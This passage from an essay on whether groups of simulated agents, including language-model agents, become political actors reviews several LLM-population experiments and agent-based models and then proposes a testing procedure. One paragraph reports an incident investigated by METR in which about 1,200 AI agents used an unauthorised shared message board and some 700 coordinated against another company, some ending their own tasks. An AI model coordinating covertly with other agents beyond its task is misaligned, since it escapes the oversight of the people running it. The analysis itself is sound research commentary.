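His first test, which he calls emergence capacity, measures the synergy between two agents, which is the information about their next pair of guesses that their current guesses provide together but neither provides alone. A group's score is the median over all 45 pairs of agents.

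The second, the practical criterion, concerns the whole group. If *V* is the group's error and *X*ₖ is the guess of agent *k*, the score is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

The score is how well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus the sum of how well each of the ten guesses predicts it separately. If the current error fully predicts the next one but no single guess helps, the score is 1 bit. If ten identical agents alternate between 17 and 18, each guess predicts the next error perfectly, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. A negative score may therefore mean that members duplicate one another, and it doesn't rule out synergy.

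The third test looks at sets of three. *I*₃ is the information that three agents' guesses carry together about the group's next error, and

*G*₃ = *I*₃ − (the information carried by the best pair among the three).

If *G*₃ is above zero, no pair of the three contains all the information that the three contain together. The group's score is again a median, this time over 120 triplets.

Short records can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared each group's record with shuffled versions of it. Some shuffles mixed up which agent had made which guess, and others rearranged the rounds.

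### What the three prompts changed

The results below, except those in the second row, are p-values (the probability of a score at least this high if there were no real effect).

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above zero | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37 per cent | 44 per cent | 18 per cent |
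| *I*₃ above zero | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Synergy was above the null in all three conditions by the practical criterion. Only the third prompt produced stable group behaviour, meaning that three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error. *G*₃ was close to zero with the persona prompt and the third prompt, and only slightly above zero with the plain one (*p* = 0.026), so triplets added almost no information beyond that in the best pair. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

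So the third prompt gave the most predictable groups but the smallest share with significant synergy between pairs. Riedl attributes this to the agents converging on a common scheme. They received only group-level feedback, so each adapted to the total rather than to particular partners. He also found more lasting differences between agents with the persona prompt than with the plain one, and still more with the third.

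He describes the groups without stable behaviour as chaotic, but the *I*₃ result doesn't establish that. To correct for chance, he subtracted the score of records whose rounds he had shuffled in blocks of two. A group that strictly alternated between too high and too low would look the same after such a shuffle, so its corrected score would also be about zero. Some of the plain groups may have been stuck in a perfectly regular pattern.

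The synergy results also depend on the baseline. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that only halve the range, synergy between pairs appeared only under the third prompt (*p* = 0.025). When he instead removed each agent's trend over time, it appeared under every prompt except the third (*p* = 0.991). He considers the first comparison stricter, which is reasonable because feedback alone can produce synergy among agents that merely halve the range, as it does with the two beacons. But the result reverses with the choice of baseline, so it isn't a reliable basis for a test.

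The prompts didn't change the success rate, so Riedl looked in the data for a link between synergy and success. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the two together did (*p* = 0.014). He estimated that the third prompt raised the chance of success by about 3 percentage points through its effect on synergy, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). A game ends when the group succeeds, so groups that fail have more time to develop elaborate patterns. Both analyses therefore used only the first ten rounds.

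Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups running Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, solved between 5.5 and 14 per cent of their games, although at least 80 per cent of these groups had members with distinct habits. Having different roles isn't enough if the roles don't fit together. Groups running the larger Qwen3 solved 51 to 71 per cent, but individual agents could get stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others were doing, so he had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering more than once. The pooled test for *I*₃ was highly significant for Llama and not at all significant for Qwen3, so this measure of stability doesn't track success across models either.

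### Few significant groups, a highly significant total

When Riedl pooled the p-values from 600 experiments under the practical criterion, the result was below 10⁻¹⁶, even though only about 3.5 per cent of the individual experiments (about 21) had a p-value below 0.05. If there were no synergy, one would expect 5 per cent (30) by chance.

He pooled them with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln *p* over the experiments. If there were no effect, each experiment would contribute 2 on average, so 600 of them would total about 1,200, with a standard deviation of about 49. The pooled result can be highly significant even when no single experiment is. For example, if every experiment had *p* = 0.25, each would contribute 2.77, the total would be 1,664, and the pooled p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

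That resolves the apparent contradiction, but not entirely in Riedl's favour. An ordinary weak effect would also push more single experiments below 0.05. If the effect in each group were half as large as the noise in measuring it, about 13 per cent would fall below that threshold. A shortfall of nine experiments could be due to chance, but a strong pooled result with no excess of significant groups means that the p-values must cluster at moderately low values. Fisher's method assumes that p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no effect, and comparisons with shuffled versions of short records may not meet that assumption.

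The small Llama model's results give another reason for caution. Almost the same share of its groups, 3.3 per cent, had p-values below 0.05, but the pooled p-value was 1, so the pooled result evidently depends on the groups that are not significant. A pooled value of 1 is also suspicious in itself, because it means that the real records scored systematically lower than the shuffled ones. The criterion's penalty for redundancy could explain this. Most of these groups were stuck, with members moving up and down together, which gives a very negative score that shuffling partly removes.

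A second test, which doesn't use Fisher's method, provides better evidence. The corrected scores tended to lie above zero in all three conditions. But the median was only 0.073 bits when Riedl removed trends over time, and more than a quarter of groups scored below zero. The experiment therefore supports a slight tendency towards synergy in groups of this kind. It provides very little evidence about any one group, which an observer would need to decide whether that group has become an actor. Longer records would help, but the groups that coordinate best in this game leave the shortest records.

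### What the guessing game can show about an actor

This evidence bears on only part of one of Axelrod's three tests, collective action. The agents sometimes adjusted to one another in pursuit of a common result. But the game has no strong or weak members, so no agent needs protection, and it has no outsiders towards whom the group could act together.

The other two tests don't apply. Effective control requires that members be able to act against the group's wishes, and these agents can only submit numbers. Recognition requires an outside party, and there is none here.

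Even the evidence for collective action comes partly from the prompts. All three gave each agent the goal of helping its group reach the number, so Riedl wrote the group's apparent aim into every member. The third prompt also told agents to take complementary roles. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 agents can follow this instruction without seeing one another, but not that they formed a group with an aim of its own. Riedl warns that synergy is a structural property that also appears in very simple systems and implies nothing about sophisticated thought.

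### A sovereign by design

An earlier experiment, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether agents would follow the path that Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century, in which people escape a war of all against all by submitting to an absolute ruler. Its nine agents ran on GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the experiment is now more useful as history than as a guide to what current agents would do.

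Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food and eats 1 unit of food a day. Every day it may farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away, though no agent ever chose to give. The victim of a robbery either resists or concedes. If it resists, agent A beats agent B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*strength of A* − *strength of B*)).

The agents' strengths average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An agent that is 0.4 stronger than its opponent, a large gap on this scale, wins only 60 per cent of their fights, so luck plays a large part in which agents become dominant. If the victim of a robbery concedes, the robber becomes the victim's superior.

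Dai and colleagues ran this baseline version four times, and each run ended with everyone under a single ruler. In the run they chart, this happened on day 21. They also compared behaviour before and after unification in 85 runs.

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1 per cent | 3.7 per cent |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31.2 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| Farming | 47.7 per cent | 73.7 per cent |
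| Trade offers | 13.2 per cent | 22.8 per cent |

Members stopped fighting and went back to their fields, but the researchers had instructed subordinates to accept whatever their superior did and never to act against it. The group's apparent success on the test of effective control may therefore reflect those instructions. Submission was also permanent unless the superior submitted to a third agent, in which case all its subordinates did too.

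These rules make a single ruler almost inevitable. Nine agents start out independent. Each time one independent agent submits to another, the number falls by one, and no rule allows it to rise again. After eight submissions only one independent agent is left, regardless of how its subjects feel about it. The rules also partly guarantee the fall in violence. Once everybody has the same ruler, nobody may resist that ruler, so only subordinates can still fight one another. The prompt also specified that robbing subordinates would bring a superior no more fame.

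The absence of rebellion is no evidence here, although it was at least weak evidence in Axelrod's model, where members of a young cluster could refuse to pay tribute.

#### When the agents didn't submit

The rules did leave open whether agents would submit, and the variations that Dai and colleagues tried suggest that memory affected this. In the baseline, each agent remembered the last 30 events it was involved in. When the researchers cut this to a single day, unification took more than 90 days on average, and they describe cases in which it didn't happen. When they erased an agent's memory each time it became a subordinate or a superior, unification took 36 days rather than 21.

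The researchers also varied how freely the model could choose less likely words. When it could choose only from the most likely words that together made up half the probability, agents only robbed and resisted. Near the other extreme, some agents chose actions that didn't exist, such as "party" and "inherit". Changing the agents' levels of aggressiveness and greed, or using 5 or 15 agents instead of 9, made little difference by comparison.

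Memory mattered largely because of the prompt's wording. The prompt described conceding as sensible only for an agent that had already lost many times to the same robber, and an agent that can't remember earlier defeats can't tell whether it meets that condition. The opening war also came from the researchers' instructions, which told agents with too little food that their next action would be robbery.

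#### No one left outside

At the end of a run, all nine agents belonged to one group, so there were no outsiders with whom to test Axelrod's other two criteria.

A better moment would have been halfway through, when one ruler might have had four followers and another two. Even then, the rules left little room for joint action. Subordinates could choose to act only on members of their own group, so they couldn't join an attack on an outsider. A superior was supposed to protect its followers and could punish anyone who robbed them, but only by robbing the offender. Dai and colleagues measured how often agents robbed, farmed and traded, which doesn't show how often a superior came to a follower's aid.

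### Conventions without a ruler

Agents can also arrive at common behaviour when nobody commands them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) have populations of 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers its last five encounters, but isn't told that it belongs to a population.

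With all four language models tested, the whole population came to use one letter. With three of the models, this happened within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters.

The experiment rewarded agents for matching a partner, but nothing rewarded agreement across the population or favoured a particular letter. It resembles Axelrod's clusters in that no rule specified the outcome in advance. It also shows that a group can organise itself without becoming an actor. Twenty-four agents that all say "M" have a custom, like people who all drive on the right, but they don't decide anything together and no outsider deals with them.

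Ashery and colleagues found that a population of agents can favour one option even when its members show no preference individually, which they call collective bias. When agents running Llama-3.1-70B chose between Q and M with no memory, they picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet populations of these agents settled on M much more often than on Q. An observer who had tested only single agents at the start would have predicted that populations would settle on each option equally often.

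The data from Ashery and colleagues suggest that the group's preference for M was already present in each member, but showed only after certain experiences, which interaction supplied. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases. When the two letters were swapped throughout, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often, but the agents chose it in only 45.1 per cent of cases. Testing members in isolation had missed this preference because an agent on its own never has a partner who disagrees. The group's behaviour is still hard to predict from its members, as Ashery and colleagues say, but someone who knew how an agent responds to every possible history could predict it.

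They also tested whether a population would defend its convention. After every agent had settled on one letter, they added "committed" agents that always used the other. A group with effective control should be able to bring a few dissenters into line, or at least carry on without them. The committed agents were designed never to change, so the experiment could only test whether the population carried on without them, and the result depended greatly on the model. In one case, the population switched when committed agents made up just 2 per cent of it, which is a single agent in a population of 48. In another, it switched only when they made up 67 per cent, a majority. Some populations running Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

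The custom is much closer to a market price than to a law. Nobody enforces it, and it persists because each agent expects its next partner to follow it.

### Authority that members can ignore

In a more recent experiment, agents could gain influence over others that were free to refuse. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve belonged to two clans of six, and the other six had no family ties. In every round, agents formed communities with those they felt close to and discussed who should produce what. Each agent then decided how to divide its own labour. They didn't vote, and no rule obliged agents to follow a proposal.

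The researchers measured authority by how often others adopted an agent's proposals. This is a much better test of control than the one in *Artificial Leviathan*, because an agent can fail it. Authority was unequal and stayed that way. Agents that made more proposals had much more authority, but those that talked more or had earned more did not reliably have more of it. The link with proposals may be partly arithmetic, since an agent that proposes more gives others more to adopt.

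Boundaries between groups also appeared. When all agents had similar skills, about 34 per cent of proposals stayed within a clan, another 34 per cent passed between clan members and the unattached agents, and 7 per cent went from one clan to the other. But the clans existed from the start, so the simulation shows that agents act on a boundary they are given, but not that they would draw one themselves. Each community also pooled its goods and shared them out because a rule required it.

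Ji and colleagues then removed the modules that the agents used to judge one another emotionally and morally and to track their relationships. Specialisation hardly changed, but average authority fell by 70 per cent, and proposals between clans almost disappeared. So the social structure came at least partly from modules the researchers had added to the language model.

They report that the pattern held for three different models. But in their summary of the full and reduced versions, every figure they give for DeepSeek-V3 is identical to the one for GPT-4o-mini, several of them to three decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to agree that closely over 30 rounds of conversation, so it would be safer to count two confirmations than three. The third model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, showed a smaller fall in authority, of 39 per cent.

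Even if the finding is sound, it shows only that some members are influential, not that the group acts as one. A farmer whose neighbours copy her planting has authority in this sense, even if they never act as a group. To test whether a clan was an actor, one would need to give its members a problem they could handle only together, such as a demand from the other clan, and see whether they accepted a common answer.

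### Communities and coalitions

Observers of larger populations usually look for clusters first. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* reports that, on a simulated social network whose users were all chatbots, the chatbots formed communities around languages and, among English speakers, around similar posts. They engaged more with others in their own community, although nobody had told them to prefer similar partners. Like the clusters in the tribute model, these communities are only candidate groups, because people can form a cluster without ever acting together, as most readers of the same newspaper do.

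Coalitions come closer to joint action, because members have to agree on who belongs and what each will get. According to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), earlier research concentrated on two-player games and largely left out coalitions among language-model agents. The paper models coalition formation as a hedonic game, in which each agent has preferences about which group to belong to. It also gives agents a five-step procedure for evaluating possible coalitions, so that procedure would partly account for any stability that results.

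*Digital Pantheon* (2026) has agents negotiate on behalf of Flemish political parties after the 2019 election, then compares the outcome with the three-party coalition that took office and the agreement it adopted. This comparison can show whether the agents bargain realistically. But a close match wouldn't by itself show that the simulated coalition was an actor, since the model's training data may have included accounts of the real one. The three real parties became something like one actor when their ministers defended decisions that their own voters disliked, so a simulation would have to continue past the signing of the agreement to test for that.

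We also can't tell from a system's design whether its agents have become a new actor. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) sorts language-model systems into six levels, from simple text tools to large adaptive populations. Systems reach the fifth level when several agents divide up tasks and negotiate, typically with shared memory and software that coordinates them. A designer can set all of this up in an afternoon, and the agents may still only pass files to one another.

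### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the largest documented case of agents organising themselves, which was an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, not a planned test of group agency. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and its partner Redwood Research, summarised the findings. About 1,200 agents working in separate environments shared a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined a common effort against another company. One agent directed a significant part of the research, and some ended their own runs to gather information for what they called the "collective". This meets Axelrod's criterion of joint action towards an outsider, and members giving up their own task is stronger evidence of it than anything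 in the guessing game. It doesn't establish effective control, since about 500 agents stayed out of the effort and Greenblatt mentions no means of compelling them. He also doesn't describe any outsider dealing with the agents as a single party, which recognition would require.

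## How should the tests be run on a simulated population?

The incident at OpenAI happened once, so its investigators couldn't rerun it to see whether the other agents would still have worked together without the one that directed much of the research. A researcher with a simulation can rerun it as often as necessary, changing one thing each time. But a rerun is informative only if the rules leave the answer open, and models of political actors differ in how much their rules decide.

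### States that the program creates

In Axelrod's tribute model, the researcher has to look for groups after the run. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman instead used a program that contains states from the start in his 1997 book *Emergent Actors in World Politics*. A state grows by conquering its neighbours and turning them into provinces.

Cederman's *Modeling the Co-Evolution of States and Nations* describes an extended version of the book's model. It starts with 225 tiny states on a 15-by-15 grid. A state normally treats each neighbour as that neighbour last treated it, but it attacks without provocation once it is roughly 2.2 times as strong as the neighbour. The winner of a battle takes the contested square, which becomes a province and pays tax to the winner's capital. The tax rate is at most 70 per cent and falls with distance. Provinces keep the rest of their resources and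 tend to rebel when the capital is fighting on too many fronts. A successful rebel secedes, and a failed one stays in the state with no further penalty. Provinces that an enemy cuts off from their capital become independent, and the whole state collapses if the capital falls.

In the run that Cederman describes, the 225 states soon became seven, and the same seven remained after 1,500 steps. He then reran the history with nationalism added at step 500, and four states survived. In the rerun, squares with similar cultures could form nations, whose members pooled their resources, took greater risks and automatically came to one another's aid. One state went to war to free members of its nation who lived across the border. Its other neighbours attacked while its forces were busy, and it never recovered.

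Cederman's main preliminary finding was that the change to nationalist politics usually caused less conflict where states had already spread their culture to their provinces. But some of these culturally uniform systems had extremely violent wars, because nations that united across borders upset the balance of power.

In *Endogenizing geopolitical boundaries with agent-based modeling*, Cederman (2002) presents agent-based modeling as a way to avoid treating actors as permanent. In his models, states and nations are built on a grid of simpler units, so they can grow, merge and break up while the units stay the same. The models also include states that respond to one another's visible traits, such as being a democracy.

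| | Tribute model | Cederman's states |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to which group | The researcher decides afterwards | The program keeps a list |
| Rebellion | Nearly impossible against a rich leader | Possible whenever a capital is weak enough |
| Members' own foreign policy | Every actor picks its own targets | Before nationalism, only states fight foreign wars |
| Recognition | Outsiders add up individual allies | Outsiders face a state because the program gives them one |
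| Fall of the leader | The others keep their commitments | The state collapses by rule |

Cederman's model is better for studying rebellion because his provinces have the means to rebel, and whether they rebel depends on what happens during the run. The tribute model is better for studying whether a group can form where the program doesn't already define one.

### Can a new kind of actor appear?

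Cederman later criticised his own models on similar grounds. In *Growing Sovereignty* (2005), Cederman and Girardin distinguish the rise and fall of particular states from the appearance of a new type of actor. The earlier models produce only the first, because their code links every province directly to a capital and gives every state a sharp border. They call Axelrod's model at least a partial exception.

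They wanted to model how European kingdoms that had ruled through local lords came to rule their subjects directly. They began with a kingdom strung out along a line, like settlements in a river valley. Each level of government takes a share *k* of the income below it, and a fraction δ of the revenue survives each step of distance. A province *i* steps from the capital produces 1 unit. If the capital taxes it directly, the capital receives

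*k*δⁱ.

If the revenue passes through a lord at every step, each of them keeps a share, and the capital receives

(*k*δ)ⁱ.

With *k* = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, a province three steps away yields 0.256 under direct rule but only 0.064 through lords. Direct rule raises more from every province beyond the first step, so under this assumption no king would have used lords.

The result changes if the capital has full power up to a certain distance and none beyond it. If it can reach only one step along a line of three provinces, direct rule raises 0.5, while a chain of lords raises 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. As better roads and administration extend the capital's reach, direct rule becomes the better choice. Whether lords can exist at all in this model therefore depends on how the modeller assumes power falls with distance.

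Cederman and Girardin then built a simulation on a 30 by 30 grid, with a smoother version of this second curve. A conquering state absorbs its victim whole, and the victim keeps its provinces under it, so conquest creates layers of lords. A strong enough capital can later bypass a lord and tax the lord's provinces directly. Better technology was enough to move the simulated states from indirect to direct rule. This simulation comes closer to a new kind of actor than the 1997 model did. Its code still specifies conquest, subordination and bypassing, but not how deep the hierarchies become or when they flatten.

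Epstein (1999) argues that an agent-based model shows certain rules are enough to generate a pattern. Cederman's rules are enough to generate a few large states from many small ones, but that doesn't show that real states formed this way. It also doesn't show that conquest turns a set of villages into one actor, because the program represents them as one from the moment of conquest.

### Later versions of the tribute model

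Minta Gómez (2024), in *Complex Behaviors in Artificial Societies*, placed the tribute model's actors on a two-dimensional grid, where each had four neighbours. In other versions, every actor could interact with every other, or interaction fell off exponentially with distance. Coalitions appeared as densely connected parts of the network of commitments. The intervals between violent conflicts had a heavy-tailed distribution, so very long intervals were more common than in a bell curve.

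Realistic war statistics are not evidence of new actors. In the tribute model, conflict sizes follow power laws on both a line and a grid, with many small conflicts and a few enormous ones. *Modeling the size of wars* (Cederman 2003) produces the same type of pattern from states that the program defines in advance, so the pattern doesn't show whether the groups in either model are actors.

Another version replaces the ten actors with real countries, linked by the defence pacts in force in 1945, 1960, 1980 or 2007, and uses steel production to measure wealth. Early wars usually gave way to a fixed hierarchy of payments, often with one dominant country, and higher rates of tribute generally left the world poorer. But the alliances never change. Countries don't threaten their allies, and after one country has paid another, neither may threaten the other again. Allies help only a country under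 attack. These rules make rebellion by an ally and joint attacks impossible, so this version can't be used to test for either.

None of these projects set out to reapply Axelrod's three tests. Minta Gómez lists the tests, but the stated aims concern the statistics of conflicts, wealth and coalitions. Axelrod judged the clusters by eye in the 1990s, and they still need a systematic test.

The procedure below is a proposal. Where an earlier study supports a step, the study is named. The order of the steps, the counting method and the rules for interpreting the results are new.

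### List what the rules guarantee

For each test, the researcher should describe an event that would fail it, then try to set up a situation in which the program would produce that event. If no such situation exists, a pass is built into the program and should not count as evidence. In Cederman's model, for example, no state can survive the loss of its capital. In the tribute model, a demand by followers can't start a war against their own leader if that leader has wealth of 1,000 or more.

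The list should come from the code, because descriptions of models contain mistakes. Cederman and Girardin write that a state attacks when its share of two states' combined resources exceeds 2.5. No share can exceed 1, so the program must have used some other condition. For language-model agents, the prompts are part of the rules, so the list should include instructions such as the one in *Artificial Leviathan* never to act against a superior.

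Suematsu, Takadama and colleagues (2003), in *Analyzing the agent-based model and its implications*, complained that agent-based models had no general design method and were difficult to validate for accuracy. Listing the results a model is guaranteed to produce doesn't show that the model is accurate, but it stops the researcher from mistaking the model's assumptions for its findings.

### Choose the groups before counting

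The researcher should choose candidate groups by a stated rule, using different years from the ones used for testing. In the tribute model, fighting together raises commitments. If the researcher picks groups by their commitments in year 200 and then counts their joint wars up to that year, the same wars are used both to choose the groups and as evidence that they are new actors. Counting from year 201 instead largely avoids this, although commitments still make later joint wars likely.

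Minta Gómez uses a measure called modularity, which could replace Axelrod's threshold of 50 per cent:

*Q* = (ties inside groups − ties expected inside groups by chance) / all ties.

If a network has 40 ties, 30 of them inside groups, and 18 would be expected there by chance, *Q* is (30 − 18)/40 = 0.3. A program can search for the division with the highest *Q*. It will find a division that looks good even in a random network, so the researcher should run the same search on randomly rewired networks and compare the best scores.

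The groups should also survive reasonable changes to the rule, such as a somewhat higher threshold of commitment. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study of overconfident states in a grid model of war, is an example of thorough checking. It ran the model 50 times for each of 162 combinations of grid size, borders, number of states and two other settings. In every combination, overconfident states won out as long as war used up fairly few resources. By comparison, *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* notes that most earlier models of political units, including Cederman's 1997 model, relied on few runs and looked only at the units' size.

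### Count chances as well as events

A count of rebellions means little without the number of occasions on which members could have rebelled, and the other counts need a denominator too. If members with a real choice rebel half the time, there is still a one in eight chance that three occasions will pass without a rebellion.

| What to count | What to divide it by |
|---|---|
| Members who attack the leader or refuse its demands | Occasions when the rules allowed them to |
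| Members who bargain with, pay or fight an outsider alone | All dealings between members and outsiders |
| Disputes in which all members take one side | Disputes in which they could have divided |
| Strong members who defend a weak one at some cost | Attacks on weak members that the strong could have ignored |

Payments matter as much as wars, because a successful revolt against a rich leader in the tribute model ends in a payment rather than a battle.

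### Compare with groups that mean nothing

Neighbours often fight on the same side only because they are near the same enemies. A researcher should therefore make the same counts for shuffled groups, which have the same number of members as the real groups but are formed without regard to who is committed to whom. The shuffled groups should match the real ones in everything that isn't being tested. For example, if only neighbours can fight together, the shuffled groups must also consist of neighbours.

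That can leave very few groups to compare. Ten actors in a circle form only ten sets of four neighbours. Even if the candidate group is the most united of the ten, any given set has a one in ten chance of ranking first. A convincing result would need many runs or a larger population. In Riedl's study of the guessing game, changing the baseline reversed the verdict on synergy, which is a reason to report more than one null model.

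Researchers should also try the whole method on cases where they know the answer. *A Monte Carlo analysis of false inference in spatial conflict event studies* takes a similar approach to statistics on war, generating artificial conflicts on maps of real countries to study how research on such events can reach false conclusions. Cederman's model would be useful here because its program keeps a list of which province belongs to which state. A researcher could give a colleague only the record of who fought whom and see whether the tests recover the states on the list. If the tests fail there, they're unlikely to work on clusters whose status is in doubt.

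### Change the group and run it again

Next, the researcher should save the simulation, change one thing and restart it.

Removing the leader tests whether the others act together without it. In the tribute model, however, deleting an actor also breaks the chain of neighbours that allies need, so the group might stop fighting together for purely geographical reasons. Making the leader poor but leaving it in place is a better test. For comparison, the researcher should then do the same to another member of about the same wealth, because a group may break up when it loses any large part of its strength.

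Replacing members one at a time tests whether the group's conduct outlasts the individuals. Each replacement should start with no commitments or memories. If it soon behaves like its predecessor, the group, or the position within it, may be shaping its behavior, or the two may behave alike because they run on the same language model and have the same habits. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher should also put a copy of the replacement outside the group and see whether it behaves differently there.

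Offering members an exit shows whether they stay by choice. Cederman's provinces can leave only by winning a war, and the subordinates in *Artificial Leviathan* couldn't leave of their own accord. A researcher could let each member leave without penalty, then repeat the run with a larger penalty. If half the group leaves at a penalty of zero and nobody leaves at 100, fear of the penalty was holding the group together. Agents that follow simple rules need a rule for when to leave, and whoever writes it can easily determine the result. Language-model agents can choose for themselves, although the wording of the offer will affect their choices.

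### Hide the group from outsiders

To test recognition, the researcher makes two copies of the simulation just before an outsider decides whom to threaten. The outsider can see who belongs to the group in only one copy. If it makes the same choice in both, its choice didn't depend on that information. Only this first choice gives a clean comparison, because one different decision can change what happens afterward.

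To test whether an outsider recognises a group, the researcher has to hide only the group's membership and leave the actors' commitments visible. Hiding the commitments in Axelrod's tribute model would change an outsider's choices, but it would show only that the outsider takes individual allies into account. Membership can't be hidden separately in that model, because the actors have no information about it apart from the commitments.

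With language-model agents, the researcher can give two copies of an outsider the same facts about four villages and tell only one copy that the villages have formed a league. If the two copies behave differently, the cause may just be the word "league", which appears in many history books in the model's training data. The researcher should therefore tell a third copy about a league whose members have never helped one another. If the outsider treats this league the same way as the real one, its recognition of the real league is poor evidence that the villages have become a new actor.

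### An invented log of forty disputes

The following log is invented and shows only how the arithmetic works. Eight villages, A to H, share a valley. They have had forty disputes with kingdoms outside the valley, and in each dispute every village either supported or opposed the kingdom. Villages A to D are the candidate group, which the researcher picked from earlier records of who paid tribute to whom. A is the richest. Any two villages can fight together, so geography doesn't restrict the shuffled groups.

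| Disputes | Villages A to D | Villages E to H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All on one side | All on the same side as A to D |
| 18 | All on one side | Two with A to D, two against |
| 12 | Three on one side, one on the other (B, C and D four times each) | Two on each side |

Villages E to H divide into every possible pairing equally often. The candidate group took one side in 28 of the 40 disputes, or 70 per cent.

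Eight villages form 70 different sets of four, so the researcher can check all 69 others instead of shuffling at random. In the first ten disputes, every set was united. In each of the next 18, six villages were on the same side, and they form 15 sets of four, of which 14 are not the candidate. In each of the last 12, the larger side had five villages, which form 5 sets. The average for the other sets is

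(69 × 10 + 14 × 18 + 5 × 12) / 69 ≈ 14.5 disputes,

or 36 per cent. None of them was united in more than 23. If the candidate were no different from the rest, it would have a chance of only 1 in 70 of coming first.

The ten disputes in which the whole valley agreed don't help distinguish the candidate from the other groups. Without them, the candidate was united in 18 of 30 disputes (60 per cent), compared with an average of 15 per cent for the others. The researcher should also check how many separate wars the log covers. If the 18 disputes that set the group apart all belong to one long war, they are closer to a single observation than to 18.

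So far, the group passes the test of joint action. The researcher then reruns each dispute from a saved copy in which A is poor and takes no side. The valley still unites in the same ten disputes. In the other thirty, the seven remaining villages divide four against three, and B, C and D all take the same side in only four of those thirty disputes.

| | Members on one side | Average for other sets of the same size |
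|---|---|---|
| A to D, original log | 28 of 40 (70 per cent) | 36 per cent |
| B to D, with A out of action | 14 of 40 (35 per cent) | 36 per cent |

Without A, the other three are no more united than any three villages in the valley, even though three villages can agree more easily than four. When the researcher makes C poor and neutral instead, A, B and D still take the same side in 31 disputes. The group's unity therefore depended on A. Someone who counts empires as actors may still count the group as an actor, with A as its core. But the log no longer supports the claim that four villages had become a new actor, because it would look the same if three of them were following A.

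The reruns are a little unfair to the group because each covers a single dispute, which leaves no time to find a new leader. Even a country may be in disarray for a week after its president dies. The researcher should therefore let the simulation continue without A for another forty disputes. If B takes over and the members are soon united in about 70 per cent of disputes again, the role of leader has survived the loss of the village that first held it.
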